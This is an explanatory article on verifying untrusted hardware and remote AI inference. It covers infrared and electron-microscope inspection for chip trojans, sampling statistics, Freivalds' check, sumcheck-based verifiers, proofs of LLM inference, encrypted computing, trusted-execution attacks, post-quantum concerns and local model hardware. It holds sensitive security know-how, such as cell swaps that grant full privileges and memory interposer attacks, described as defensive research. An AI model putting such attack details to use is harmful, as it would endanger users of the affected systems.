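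The pictures show details down to about a micrometre. A typical logic gate on a 28 nm chip is about 0.8 µm tall, too small to see clearly. bunnie studios' *IRIS (Infra-Red, in situ) Project Updates* reports that an inspector has a reasonable chance of counting every gate on a 130 nm chip, but on a 22 nm chip can only rule out more than a couple of dozen extra flip-flops, cells that each store one bit. The back of that 22 nm sample was unpolished, so a better finish would improve the result. Neither picture reveals much about the upper wiring layers, where Huang's cipher trojan would be.

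Huang built a machine for about €5,000 that photographs a whole chip in minutes, and a manual set-up costs less than €300. He expects a few people to use such machines to publish reference pictures, and everyone else to compare their own chips with those pictures. If the chip's layout is public, users can also check the reference pictures against it, so they don't have to trust whoever took the pictures.

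Huang would add an electrical test, called a scan chain, to cover details too small to photograph. It links the chip's flip-flops in a line, so that a tester can load a pattern of bits, let the gates between the flip-flops act on it and read out the result. A trojan could give the right answers during the test and misbehave afterwards, but it would need extra gates. The designer therefore has to make the test complicated enough that faking it takes more gates than could be hidden from the camera, which at 22 nm means dozens.

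A scan test should catch the altered random number generator, since a flip-flop stuck at 1 cannot pass on a 0. But Intel left scan chains out of that circuit because attackers can use them to read secrets. Huang suggests letting owners run the test once and then disable it permanently. The combination would probably still miss A2, which adds only one gate and is unlikely to activate during a scan. Huang hopes eventually to prove how much logic an attacker could hide from a given test.

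### How much memory a Baochip-1x could hide

An attacker can use hidden memory to store malicious code or copied keys. In a May 2026 post on bunniestudios, Huang explains that a few extra kilobytes would not noticeably enlarge the Baochip-1x or raise its power use beyond normal variation. Software also cannot find hidden memory that responds only to a secret sequence of words.

An infrared picture can show blocks of memory, because each block needs address circuits and amplifiers around its storage cells, and even the smallest is far larger than the details IRIS resolves. Huang found the same number of blocks in the Baochip-1x as in its published source code.

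He then asked whether an attacker could enlarge an existing block. In one block, the pictures show 32 column circuits and four sections. Each column circuit serves four storage cells per row, and the source code implies 64 rows per section. That gives 32 × 4 × 64 × 4 = 32,768 bits, which matches the 1,024 words of 32 bits in the source code. Extra columns would be visible in the pictures, but a single extra row in a section would not, and it would hold 32 × 4 = 128 bits, enough for a copy of one AES key.

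An attacker who could only order standard memory blocks from the factory would have to add a level of address circuitry to add even one row, and the change in size would be visible. Someone inside the factory who could redraw the block by hand might succeed, and Huang calls detecting that "a coin toss". He concludes that inspection reduces the space for hidden memory from several kilobytes to at most a few dozen bytes.

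That bound depends partly on detailed pictures that Fail Sec Labs took with an expensive laser microscope, which few people have. Someone with a home set-up can count the blocks and see many of the finer details, but less clearly. A few dozen bytes can still hold a key, though the attacker would also have to hide the logic that copies the key and later leaks it.

The keyboard and screen need checking too, so Betrusted's designers chose parts that people can check by eye. Owners can pull out the keyboard, which contains only switches and wires, and hold it up to a light. The screen's transistors are large enough to examine with a cheap USB microscope. After checking everything, the owner generates the keys inside the device and seals it, to avoid having to inspect it again each time it has been out of sight. The seal only delays an attacker, and the best attack Huang knew of on the encryption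 of Betrusted's FPGA took about 24 hours with physical access to the device.

### Comparing microscope images with the layout

A scanning electron microscope can show every cell on a chip, but the inspector has to destroy the chip to expose them. Puschner, Moos and colleagues tested this method on four real chips in *Red Team vs. Blue Team*. They could not add trojans to finished silicon, so Moos, who had designed the chips, altered the layout files instead. Compared with its altered layout, each chip appeared to have four extra logic cells and six cells of the wrong type. The other researchers did not know what to look for or where, according to Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips*.

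They milled and etched away the back of each chip, took several thousand pictures of the lowest layer and lined them up with the layout. Where the layout showed only filler, their program looked for vias, the metal plugs that connect transistors to the wiring. It compared every other cell with a picture of a cell of the same type. Dorschel and colleagues later reanalysed the pictures with a new method for finding replaced cells. In the table, false alarms are in brackets:

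| Node | Cells on the chip | Imaging time | Added cells found | Replaced cells found | Replaced cells found by Dorschel and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 453,850 | 34 hours | 4 of 4 (0) | 6 of 6 (136) | 6 of 6 (30) |
| 65 nm | 571,060 | 23 hours | 4 of 4 (0) | 6 of 6 (6) | 6 of 6 (over 5,000) |
| 40 nm | 917,819 | 53 hours | 4 of 4 (4) | 6 of 6 (11) | 6 of 6 (16) |
| 28 nm | 1,467,851 | 36 hours | 4 of 4 (17) | 3 of 6 (343) | 6 of 6 (91) |

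The first team found 37 of the 40 changes, with 517 false alarms among 3.4 million cells, few enough for a person to look at each one. Dust and debris caused 161 of the false alarms, and a cleanroom would prevent most of those.

Dorschel and colleagues represented each cell by the positions of its vias. They built a reference for every cell type from 50 examples, keeping only vias that appeared in most of them, and flagged a cell if another type's reference fitted it better. This method found all the replaced cells but did badly at 65 nm, where the program misidentified bright spots in the images as vias. The researchers therefore recommend using both methods.

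Moos placed the changes at random, but a real attacker would choose cells that look alike. At 28 nm, Dorschel and colleagues found five pairs of cell types that do different jobs but have identical via patterns. They found one such pair at 90 nm, one at 40 nm, and only near matches at 65 nm. Most pairs had opposite functions, such as an inverter, which flips a bit, and a buffer, which passes it on unchanged. In the 28 nm layout of Ibex, an open RISC-V processor, swapping two such cells was enough to give every program full privileges. They did not manufacture the altered chip.

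A sharper microscope would not help much to distinguish cells whose vias are in the same places, but designers can avoid these lookalikes when choosing cells. Excluding nine cell types from the 28 nm design increased its area by 0.013% and slowed the chip by 0.047%. An attacker could still insert one of the excluded cells, but it would no longer resemble the cell it replaced. Anyone can look for lookalikes in an open process design kit, but if the kit is closed, outsiders would first have to photograph a chip.

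Doping changes are harder to find. Huang wrote in 2023 that they cannot be seen with electron microscopes, but Dorschel and colleagues point to methods that can show them. They expect good pictures of the doping across a whole die to be costly. An inspector worried mainly about the random number generator could photograph that circuit alone. Pictures of the lowest layer would miss Huang's cipher trojan, so to find it an inspector would have to strip and photograph the wiring one layer at a time.

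X-rays could in principle image the chip without destroying it. The kind used at airports shows the size of a die and its connecting wires but almost nothing of its circuits. X-ray ptychography, which reconstructs a three-dimensional image from the way a chip scatters a very bright beam, can show individual transistors. In 2024 bunnie studios put the scanning time at about three hours for "20 cubic microns". Even if that means a cube 20 µm on each side, a chip of 1 mm² would take 2,500 such scans, or about ten months. The beam also comes from a synchrotron, a particle accelerator the size of a building, which Dorschel and colleagues still described as a requirement in 2026. Owners who cannot carry their chips there and back in person would have to trust couriers again.

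### How many chips to destroy

Microscope checks can still protect buyers if inspectors destroy some chips and people use the others. Suppose a share *p* of the chips is altered and inspectors pick *n* at random. If a check always recognises an altered chip, the probability that all *n* checks miss is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

For a 95% chance of finding at least one altered chip, the probability of finding none must be no more than 0.05. When *p* is small, this requires an *n* of about 3 ÷ *p*.

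| Share of chips altered | Checks needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| All | 1 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| One in a million | About 3 million |

Sampling works best against changes to the masks, which affect many chips at once. If a mask holds 40 copies of a chip and an attacker alters only one, *p* is 2.5% and 119 random checks are enough. More checks are needed if a check can miss an altered chip. If each check detects an altered chip only half the time and 1% of the chips are altered, 598 checks are needed.

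Puschner and colleagues needed 36 hours to photograph their 28 nm chip. At that rate, photographing 299 chips would occupy one microscope for 15 months. But checking one sample can serve millions of buyers, and laboratories that distrust each other can share the work. If ten laboratories check 30 chips each and one lies about its results, the other nine still have a 93% chance of finding an alteration that affects 1% of chips.

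Sampling does not protect a person the attacker has singled out. If an attacker alters one chip in a million and makes sure it reaches a particular journalist, 299 random checks have about a 0.03% chance of including it. If the attacker swaps the chip in the post, after the inspectors have taken their samples, sampling cannot detect the swap.

The journalist can reduce the danger by buying in a way the attacker cannot predict, such as choosing a device from a shop shelf. To reach her, the attacker then has to alter many chips, which makes inspectors more likely to find one. If a fraction *p* of the chips is altered and inspectors check *n* of them, the chance that she gets an altered chip and the inspectors find none is *p*(1 − *p*)ⁿ. This chance is greatest when *p* = 1 ÷ (*n* + 1), and with 299 checks it is at most about 0.12%. The protection lasts only until someone can get hold of the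 device she bought. After that, she needs a seal, or a method such as IRIS that examines her own chip.

### When every chip is different

Giving each person a unique layout removes most of the benefit of shared checking. A factory making identical chips does not know which one will go to the journalist, but it can identify hers by a unique layout if it knows who ordered that design. It can then alter only her chip, and checking other people's chips would not reveal the change. Destructively inspecting her only chip would show whether it had been altered, but would leave her without one.

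She could order many copies of her own design, destroy a random sample to check them under a microscope, and use one of the others. wafer.space's customers receive 1,000 dies anyway, which would be enough. But each owner would have to pay for a separate set of microscope checks, while millions of buyers of a common chip could share the cost of one set. She could also examine her chip with IRIS and compare it with her own layout file, but at 22 nm this could miss a couple of dozen extra flip-flops.

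Chips with a common layout can still differ from person to person, through FPGA configurations or keys derived from physical variation between chips. The factory then makes one design for everybody, so each chip that inspectors destroy gives evidence about all the others.

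## Using fast chips one does not trust

Large AI models need chips far faster than any that an owner can inspect, and those chips usually sit in somebody else's building. A small trusted chip can still help, either by checking the fast chip's results or by disguising the data before the fast chip receives it.

### Checking a matrix product

Neural networks spend most of their time multiplying matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. A slow chip can check such a product without redoing it, by a method that the computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds published in 1977. Suppose a trusted chip asks a fast one to multiply *A*, with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), by *B*, with rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The correct product *C* has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). The trusted chip picks a random vector, say *r* = (2, 3), and multiplies both sides by it:

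*Br* = (5×2 + 6×3, 7×2 + 8×3) = (28, 38)

*A*(*Br*) = (1×28 + 2×38, 3×28 + 4×38) = (104, 236)

*Cr* = (19×2 + 22×3, 43×2 + 50×3) = (104, 236)

The results agree, so the trusted chip accepts *C*. If the fast chip had returned 51 instead of 50, the last number would have been 239, and the trusted chip would have rejected the product.

The check misses an error only if the random numbers cancel it. The vector (2, 0) would have missed this one, because it multiplies the second column, which contains the 51, by 0. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) shows that if every entry of *r* is 0 or 1, a wrong product passes at most half the time, so twenty checks with fresh vectors have at most a one in a million chance of missing it. Using larger random numbers reduces the number of checks needed. *Maverick* (2026), which describes a way to delegate AI computations, uses a finite field,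 a number system that typically wraps round to 0 at a large prime *p*. A single check then misses an error with probability at most 1/*p*.

The check saves more work as the matrices get larger. Multiplying two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices in the ordinary way takes 4,096³, or about 69 billion, multiplications. The check takes 3 × 4,096², or about 50 million, nearly 1,400 times fewer. The saving on real chips is smaller than this count suggests, because they run large multiplications more efficiently than small ones. *Kernel Contracts* (2026) found that ten repetitions of the check, run one after another, took 3–12% as long as the multiplication even for very large matrices. Running all ten together was six to seven times faster on an Nvidia H100.

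Checking is harder when a chatbot writes a reply, because it produces one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and so multiplies a matrix of weights by a single vector. *Maverick* points out that checking this product takes as much work as computing it. But the weights stay the same from one token to the next, so the trusted chip can multiply them by *r* once in advance and store the result. Each later check of a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix takes about 8,000 multiplications instead of 17 million. The trusted chip must keep *r* secret, because a fast chip with access to *r* could return wrong results that pass the check. The shortcut fails for attention, the step in which a model compares the current token with all the earlier ones, because both inputs to that multiplication change.

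Rounding can also make a chip that is working correctly fail an exact check. AI chips round floating-point numbers after each step, so the result depends slightly on the order of the steps. *Slalom* (2018), an early system in which a protected processor sends the matrix work to an untrusted graphics chip, avoids this by converting everything to whole numbers. *Communication-Efficient Verifiable Attention for LLM Inference* (2026) keeps floating-point numbers and accepts any difference within a tolerance measured on correct runs. This is easier to fit to existing software, but small deliberate errors within the tolerance can go undetected.

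The checker also needs the weights, or help from someone who has them. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) notes that an auditor cannot multiply the weights by a random vector when the company has published only a fingerprint of them. Freivalds' check therefore suits open-weight models on rented machines, but a user needs a proof to check a closed model.

### A slow chip that questions a fast one

Freivalds' check covers one multiplication at a time, and the trusted chip has to do every step in between. *Verifiable ASICs* (Wahby, Howald and colleagues, 2016) presents a pair of ASICs (chips designed for one purpose) that can check a whole computation. The system, Zebra, is for a government or company that trusts only an old factory. That factory makes the verifier, an untrusted advanced factory makes the prover, and a trusted integrator joins them in one package. For each input *x*, the prover returns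 an output *y* and responds to the verifier's challenges about the steps that produced it. The pair is worth building only if it costs less than a chip from the old factory that does the computation itself.

The designers write the computation as layers of additions and multiplications in a finite field. The verifier starts from the outputs the prover claims. With two outputs, for example, it draws a straight line through the first at position 0 and the second at position 1, then reads off the value at a random position. If either output is wrong, this line differs from the true one, and two different lines meet at no more than one point, so the value is almost certainly wrong too. The verifier doesn't know the true value, but that value can be written as a sum over the gates of the layer, and the prover has to show that the sum equals the value the verifier read off.

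It does this with a procedure called sumcheck. For example, the prover might claim that the values of the function *f*(*a*, *b*) = 2*a* + 3*b* + *ab* at the four points where *a* and *b* are each 0 or 1 add up to 11.

1. The prover adds up over *b* only and sends the result as a formula in *a*, which is 5*a* + 3.
2. The verifier puts in 0 and 1, gets 3 + 8 = 11, and accepts so far. It then picks a random value, say *a* = 10, where the formula gives 53.
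3. The prover sends *f*(10, *b*) = 13*b* + 20. The verifier puts in 0 and 1 and gets 20 + 33 = 53, as it should.
4. The verifier picks *b* = 7, where this formula gives 111, and computes *f*(10, 7) itself. It is 111.

To pass off 12 as the sum, a prover would have to send a false formula in the first step, such as 6*a* + 3. At *a* = 10 that formula gives 63 instead of 53, so the prover now has to justify another false number, which the verifier detects in the last step. The prover gets away with it only if the verifier happens to pick a point where the false and true formulas agree.

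Adding up 2ᵏ terms takes *k* rounds, so the verifier's work grows slowly. In Zebra, the last step of each layer asks for values from the layer before it in the computation, and those become the next thing the prover has to defend. After the final layer the question is about the inputs, which the verifier already has. For a computation with *d* layers of *G* gates, the probability that it accepts a wrong output is less than

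(log₂|*y*| + 5*d* log₂*G*) ÷ *p*

where |*y*| is the number of outputs and the first logarithm is rounded up. With 20 layers of 16,384 gates, as many outputs, and *p* = 2⁶¹ − 1, this is less than one in a quadrillion. The bound doesn't depend on how clever or powerful the prover is.

The prover pays heavily for this. By Wahby and colleagues' cost formulas, it does about 200 multiplications for each gate, but a multiplication that takes 220 nanojoules at 350 nm takes only 0.21 at 45 nm. Counting multiplications alone, and assuming that half the gates multiply, the energy for one run of that example is roughly:

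| Chip | Multiplications | Energy |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted 350 nm chip doing the computation itself | 164,000 | 36 mJ |
| Trusted 350 nm verifier | 100,000 | 22 mJ |
| Untrusted 45 nm prover | 64 million | 13.5 mJ |

The verifier and prover together use 35.5 mJ, so they barely break even with factories about twelve years of progress apart. A newer prover would use almost no energy by comparison, but the verifier would still use 22 mJ, so the gain in this example could never reach a factor of two.

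Wahby and colleagues reached the same conclusion with fuller accounting, using simulations and a cost model instead of finished chips. Zebra beat the trusted chip working alone only when the two chips were more than a decade apart in technology, and only for large computations naturally expressed as additions and multiplications. With a 350 nm verifier and a 7 nm prover, it won by two to three times on large number-theoretic transforms, which are common in signal processing and cryptography, and by about two times on several hundred parallel elliptic-curve operations. Even then, it used orders of magnitude more resources than running the computation on the fast chip without checks.

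These gains exclude the work of preparing the verifier's questions, which is about as much as the computation itself. Zebra's operator would receive the questions on an encrypted hard drive, and a 10-terabyte drive would last about a day. *Full Accounting for Verifiable Outsourcing* (Wahby, Ji and colleagues, 2017), the follow-up paper, calls this a "preposterous assumption". Its new system, Giraffe, prepares questions for one small computation and reuses them across many identical copies. When everything is counted, Giraffe breaks even on running costs at about 30 copies.

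The gap between factories is wide enough for this approach today, since a trusted 130 nm chip made with an open process design kit is more than twenty years behind the best foundries' technology. The kind of computation matters more, because comparisons and other non-arithmetic operations make the circuit much larger. Someone who already trusts a reasonably modern processor is usually better off running the program on that.

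Zebra also assumes that the prover can communicate only with the verifier, and only through the agreed connection. Isolating the prover in this way could require separate power supplies and shielding. Without that isolation, a hardware trojan in the prover could answer every question correctly and still send the data out by radio, and the verifier's checks would not detect the leak.

### Proofs for AI models

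An AI company's customer faces a similar problem, because the provider could substitute a smaller model, shorten the answer or change the sampling, and the customer would see only text. Recent proof systems use the same sumcheck procedure for the matrix products. For other functions, the provider proves that every step appears in a published table of permitted inputs and outputs. The provider also publishes a commitment, a short fingerprint that fixes the weights. A hash of the proof so far replaces the verifier's random questions, so the customer can check the proof later without interacting with the provider.

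Proving is slow because it has to account for every intermediate number. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reports that proving one step of light retraining for a 7-billion-parameter model, layer by layer, used about 2.9 terabytes of graphics memory in total. AI chips are also built for low-precision arithmetic, which helps little with these proofs.

In 2025 the whole idea looked impractical. *DiFR* (2025) cites one system that needed about 2,646 seconds per token for a 7-billion-parameter model. It also cites an estimate that another, zkLLM, would take 18 days to prove a 2,000-token reply from a 13-billion-parameter model, at 803 seconds a pass. The 18 days assume a separate proof for each token. But one pass covers 2,048 tokens, so proving a finished reply all at once takes about 0.4 seconds per token. Sable, a newer system, takes about 0.02 seconds per token for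 a 32-billion-parameter model. DeepProve, also newer, takes about 0.7 seconds per token for a far smaller model, but it runs without a graphics chip. Because the hardware differs, the table allows only rough comparisons:

| System | Model | Proving speed | What the customer checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 388 s per pass | 183 kB in 2.4 s |
| DeepProve | Gemma 3, 270 million | 86 tokens a minute, without a graphics chip | A proof that takes 1–3.7 s |
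| Attestable | Gemma 4, 31 billion | 53 tokens a second | 4.4–7.9 MiB |
| Sable | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 4,096 tokens in 92.5 s | 134.8 MiB in 19 s |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 401 billion | 111 tokens a second, in batches | 18.8 MB |

The zkLLM figures come from *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), and the DeepProve and Attestable figures come from Xia and colleagues. The remaining figures come from Solberg's *Sable* (2026).

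Sable covers a whole reply, including the sampling and the decision to stop. A proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as computing the same tokens, and costs 6.4 cents for 4,096 tokens at public prices. Solberg first had to convert the model to use only whole numbers, because a proof needs one exact answer. The converted model's most likely next token matched the original's at 86.3% of positions in a standard test text. Two other models converted in the same way stayed within two points of their originals on tests of knowledge and arithmetic, so the damage to useful answers may be small. A user with the open weights can recompute Sable's fingerprint, and so knows exactly which model the proof is about.

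FlashProve comes from Anthropic, which is interested in it partly for its own closed models. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) suggests that such proofs could also help to verify agreements on the pace of AI development. The proofs are zero-knowledge, so they hide the weights. A computer-checked proof in the language Lean confirms that the protocol is secure, but does not cover the code that runs it. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, puts the overhead at 70 to 95 times. The speed in the table is for processing text. By default, each proof confirms only one token, the most likely one to follow a stretch of 1,024. Solberg adds that FlashProve does not check random sampling or detect when a reply has been cut short. If the model is closed, the fingerprint shows customers that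 the provider keeps using the same weights, but not whether those weights contain something they would object to.

Providers would rather not change how they serve their models. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) describes proofs for models served in the ordinary way, with floating-point numbers and random sampling. Each operation has to stay within set rounding limits. The proofs are 8 MiB and take 10.1 milliseconds to check. A small trusted chip a hundred times slower than the processors in these tests, if it had enough memory, would need about half an hour to check a Sable proof but only a second to check one of Song's.

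Proofs take even less computation if they cover only a random sample of a model's layers. *Seal, Then Sample* does this for models with up to 70 billion parameters. If a provider cheats in half the layers of an 80-layer model to save money, checking eight random layers misses it less than 0.4% of the time. Sampling is a poor defence against a saboteur who needs to change only one layer, because the same check misses the change nine times out of ten.

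Even when a proof is complete and correct, the provider can still see the customer's question, because zero-knowledge hides only the provider's secrets from the customer. A proof also cannot force a company to provide a service. If the company closes the customer's account, it stops sending answers and there is nothing left to check.

### Computing on data the machine cannot read

A user can hide data from the machine that processes it, and this is simple for matrix multiplication. Suppose the private input is *x* = (3, 5) and the weights *W* have rows (1, 2) and (3, 4). The trusted chip adds a random mask *m* = (40, 12) to *x* and sends the fast chip (43, 17). The fast chip multiplies this by *W* and returns (94, 154). The trusted chip subtracts *mW*, which is (76, 128), and gets *xW* = (18, 26). If masks are drawn uniformly from a finite field, the numbers sent reveal nothing about *x*.

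*Slalom* works this way and adds Freivalds' check, so it gives both privacy and a correct answer. However, the trusted chip needs a new mask *m* every time and has to compute *mW* beforehand, which only moves this work to when the chip is less busy. The trusted chip also has to handle the steps between the matrix products.

Fully homomorphic encryption removes most of the trusted chip's work. The user encrypts the input and keeps the key, and the server adds and multiplies the encrypted numbers without reading them. Each operation increases the noise in the encryption, so the server must regularly refresh the numbers before the noise makes them impossible to decrypt correctly, and refreshing is slow. Functions other than addition and multiplication must be approximated. Secure multi-party computation instead splits the data among several servers, so that none of them can read it unless they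 collude. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) notes that both methods add significant overhead, much of it from communication when several servers take part.

The overhead depends on the model. THOR, a homomorphic system from 2024, took about ten minutes on one graphics chip to process 128 tokens with BERT, a language model with only 110 million parameters. The same chip needs a few milliseconds without encryption, so THOR was on the order of 100,000 times slower. PUMA, a multi-party system from 2023, took about five minutes to produce one token from a 7-billion-parameter model. Overheads have been falling, so these figures are best taken as upper limits. But even if PUMA were a hundred times faster, it would take three seconds per token, or about 25 minutes for a 500-token answer from a model that is small by current standards.

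Encryption alone does not show that the server ran the right program. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* argues that privacy can also reduce the computation needed to verify this. This might work because an operator who cannot read requests cannot tell a test question with a known answer from a real one. The operator can still see who is asking, when, and roughly how much, and can still refuse requests.

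### Protected processors and whose key they use

Trusted execution environments are the practical choice for large models today, because they slow an AI model by only a few percent in most uses. Before sending a request, the user's device sends the processor a fresh random number. The processor computes a fingerprint of the software it has loaded, then signs both with a key derived from a secret in the silicon. The manufacturer vouches for that key with a certificate. If the signature and certificate are valid, and the number and fingerprint match what the device expects, the device encrypts the request so that only the protected program can read it. The processor also encrypts whatever it writes to its memory chips, because somebody could tap the wires that connect them to the processor.

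In autumn 2025, academic researchers published three attacks on that memory. Each used a small circuit board placed between the processor and a memory module.

| Attack | Equipment | What it broke |
|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | About $50 | Read and altered memory protected by Intel's SGX, and defeated the attestation of AMD's SEV-SNP |
| WireTap | About $1,000 | Took the attestation key from an Intel SGX server that Intel's own checks still rated as trustworthy |
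| TEE.fail | Under $1,000 | Took keys from newer Intel and AMD servers with DDR5 memory, and used them to undermine attestation for Nvidia's AI chips |

All three exploited the same compromise. Early versions of SGX kept a record that let the processor detect whether anyone had replaced its memory with an older copy, but they could protect only a small amount of memory. To protect whole servers, the makers dropped that record and used simpler encryption. With this encryption, the same data at the same address always encrypts to the same result, so an observer can learn a good deal from the repetitions.

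Intel and AMD replied that they do not claim these products resist physical attacks on memory, and AMD said it planned no fix. That answer is reasonable for a bank worried about hackers and other customers on the same server, but much less useful to someone who wants protection from the operator, who can open the machine at any time. Buyers of AI services will mostly be worried about the operator, and the makers have not always made this difference clear in their advertising.

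Stolen attestation keys do the most damage. An attacker who has one can run an ordinary, unprotected computer and sign statements that it is a genuine protected chip. A key taken from a second-hand server anywhere, not just from the user's provider, may work until the manufacturer revokes it. A provider can reduce this risk by publishing a list of the chips in its own guarded buildings, so that users' devices reject all others, but users then have to trust the list and the guards.

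Even without an attack, every attestation depends on a key that Intel, AMD, Nvidia or another maker controls. A government could press that company to vouch for a fake chip. This is a serious weakness for anyone trying to escape central control, and the same signatures can also be used to restrict a chip's owner. According to Foresight Institute, Project Sovereign's members consider trusted execution environments less secure than people assume. But attackers could tap the external memory of the project's planned open chip too, unless the designers added stronger memory protection.

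### Cryptography that nobody can replace

The signatures themselves came into doubt in December 2026. On 2 December the US National Security Agency urged operators of the country's most sensitive systems to move faster to post-quantum cryptography, newer methods designed to resist quantum computers. The agency's notice, quoted in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026), referred to discoveries by AI companies that affect some systems in use. A week of conflicting warnings unsettled markets, according to *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026).

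Anthropic and OpenAI explained in a joint statement on 5 December (Anthropic, 2026) that, while testing unreleased models, they had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said these were no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the official American post-quantum standards. They withheld their methods and named no algorithm. Both companies will move their own systems to the new standards in the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now. Matthew Prince, the chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, had been briefed and was blunter. Tsai also quotes his advice to assume that the problem affects anything using RSA or elliptic curves, the two families behind most digital signatures.

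If Prince is right, websites can switch to a new signature scheme with an update, but some security chips cannot. A security chip starts from a small program that is fixed in its silicon and cannot be updated, which checks the signature on the first piece of firmware. If that program accepts only elliptic-curve signatures, anyone who learns to forge them can install firmware on every chip of that design. Signing keys held by the owner would not help, because the forger could fake the owner's signature as easily as the maker's. The forger could also fake attestations without having to open a server.

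Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, concludes that readiness now depends on being able to change algorithms rather than on trusting any one of them. For a chip this is only partly possible. If the firmware can replace the program that checks signatures, whoever controls the firmware can also weaken the check. A sensible compromise is to fix one very conservative scheme in the silicon and leave the rest replaceable. OpenTitan's chips can already check SLH-DSA, a post-quantum scheme whose security depends only on a hash function. Its signatures are at least 7,856 bytes long, compared with 64 for a common elliptic-curve scheme, but a chip has to check only a few when it starts. Anyone ordering a new chip design in 2027 has little reason to leave SLH-DSA out.

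An eavesdropper can record encrypted requests now and decrypt them later. The NSA warns that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data for this purpose. Someone who sends private thoughts to a protected server should insist on post-quantum encryption today, even if no practical quantum attack exists yet.

Proofs differ in how much they depend on the doubtful mathematics. zkLLM uses elliptic curves to commit to the weights. Sable and FlashProve use hashes, which Xia and colleagues describe as plausibly safe against quantum computers. Freivalds' check and the questioning in Zebra rest on no unproven assumption about what a computer can do, so no advance in AI or mathematics could help the fast chip to cheat. Zebra's designers chose its protocol because it suited hardware, but after December 2026 it also looks attractive because it needs no such assumption. Homomorphic encryption rests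 on lattices, as do most of the new standards. The joint statement says the weaknesses are unrelated to Anthropic's recent papers on lattice cryptography, so those papers need watching separately.

### Choosing a method

The right method depends mainly on whether the user worries most about a wrong answer, a leaked question or the loss of the service. Some methods combine well. For example, a protected server can attach a proof to its reply, so an attacker who breaks the protection can read the request but cannot falsify the reply. Users can also keep their most private work on their own machine and rent faster chips for the rest. For some of the remote methods, a small open chip is fast enough to serve as the user's trusted device.

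| Method | What the operator learns | Assurance that the right program ran | Extra cost | Whom the user has to trust | Suitable use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own hardware | There is no outside operator | As good as the owner's checks on the chip and software | The price of the machine, and smaller or slower models | The factory, as far as inspection leaves room for doubt | Private work, and anything that must continue if a provider withdraws |
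| Proofs | The whole request | Very strong, if the proof covers every step | About 40 to 95 times the computation in late 2026 | The mathematics, and the device that checks the proof | Audits, and requests that are not secret but where a substituted model could do harm |
| Encrypted computing | Who asks, when, and roughly how much | None without a separate check | About 100,000 times for a small model in 2024 | The mathematics or, with several servers, that they do not collude | Short, highly sensitive jobs on small models |
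| Trusted execution environment | Little, unless someone attacks the hardware | A signature that ends in the manufacturer's key | A few percent | The manufacturer, and everyone who can open the server | Large models, for users who trust the operator's physical security |

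## Running AI models on hardware one owns

Some people avoid remote machines by running open-weight models on their own computers. The software firm Caktus runs two such models on a workstation with two graphics cards. *How Caktus Runs and Uses Local Models* (McNulty and Copeland, 2026) explains that this keeps clients' code on the firm's own network and makes the firm less dependent on other companies' policies. Some of its clients forbid cloud AI altogether. How good a model an owner can run depends mainly on the machine's memory.

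### Memory and speed

The memory a model needs is roughly

number of parameters × bytes per parameter

Publishers usually release a model's parameters as 16-bit numbers, which take two bytes each. Home users often round them to four bits, or half a byte. Alibaba's Qwen3.8 27B has 27 billion parameters, which would take 54 GB at 16 bits and 13.5 GB at four. The actual four-bit file is about 17 GB, according to Tom's Hardware's *Benchmarking Qwen 3.8 27B on RTX 5090 and beyond*, because the compressed format also stores scaling factors and keeps some parts at higher precision.

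That file fits on an RTX 5090, a top gaming card with 32 GB of memory, and leaves 15 GB for the context, the intermediate results a model keeps for the text it has already processed. For Llama 3.1 8B, an older and smaller model, these results take up 128 KiB per token, or about 13 GB for a text of 100,000 tokens.

To write one token, the card has to read all the parameters from its memory. For a single user this sets a ceiling:

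tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token

The RTX 5090 reads 1.8 TB a second, so its limit for this model is 1,800 ÷ 17, or about 106 tokens a second. Multi-token prediction can exceed this limit because a small add-on predicts several tokens ahead, and the full model checks them all in one reading of its parameters.

One reading of the model's weights can also serve several requests at once. Voltgrid News' *Qwen3.8 27B Under $6,000* (2026) reports tests of small desktop computers running the same model. The fastest for one user, a $3,999.99 machine from Corsair, generated 19.8 tokens a second. With eight simultaneous requests, the best machine generated 40.0 tokens a second in total, or five per request. Data centres share each reading among many more users, which is one reason their tokens are cheap.

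Many newer models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters for each token. Their speed depends on the parameters in use, but the owner still has to store all the parameters. Inkling 2 Mini has 26 billion parameters and uses about 3 billion per token. Botmonster Tech's *Can Inkling 2 Mini replace Qwen 27B for local coding?* (2026) gives its speed as around 200 tokens a second on two RTX 3090s, gaming cards from 2020.

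An owner who accepts slow output can keep a very large model in ordinary computer memory. GLM-5.2 has 744 billion parameters and uses 40 billion of them for each token. At four bits per parameter, it needs 372 GB of memory, and the machine reads 20 GB of that for each token. A desktop computer's memory supplies about 90 GB a second, which limits output to about 4.5 tokens a second. Local Model Watch's *DeepSeek-V4.1-FlashをRTX 4090 1枚で実行* (2026) describes a test in which Axel Labs ran a 748-billion-parameter model with one gaming card and a large amount of ordinary memory.

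Memory is no longer cheap, however. A 64 GB kit cost roughly $200 in the summer of 2025 and about $600 by the end of the year, as data centres bought up the supply. At that price, 384 GB costs $3,600.

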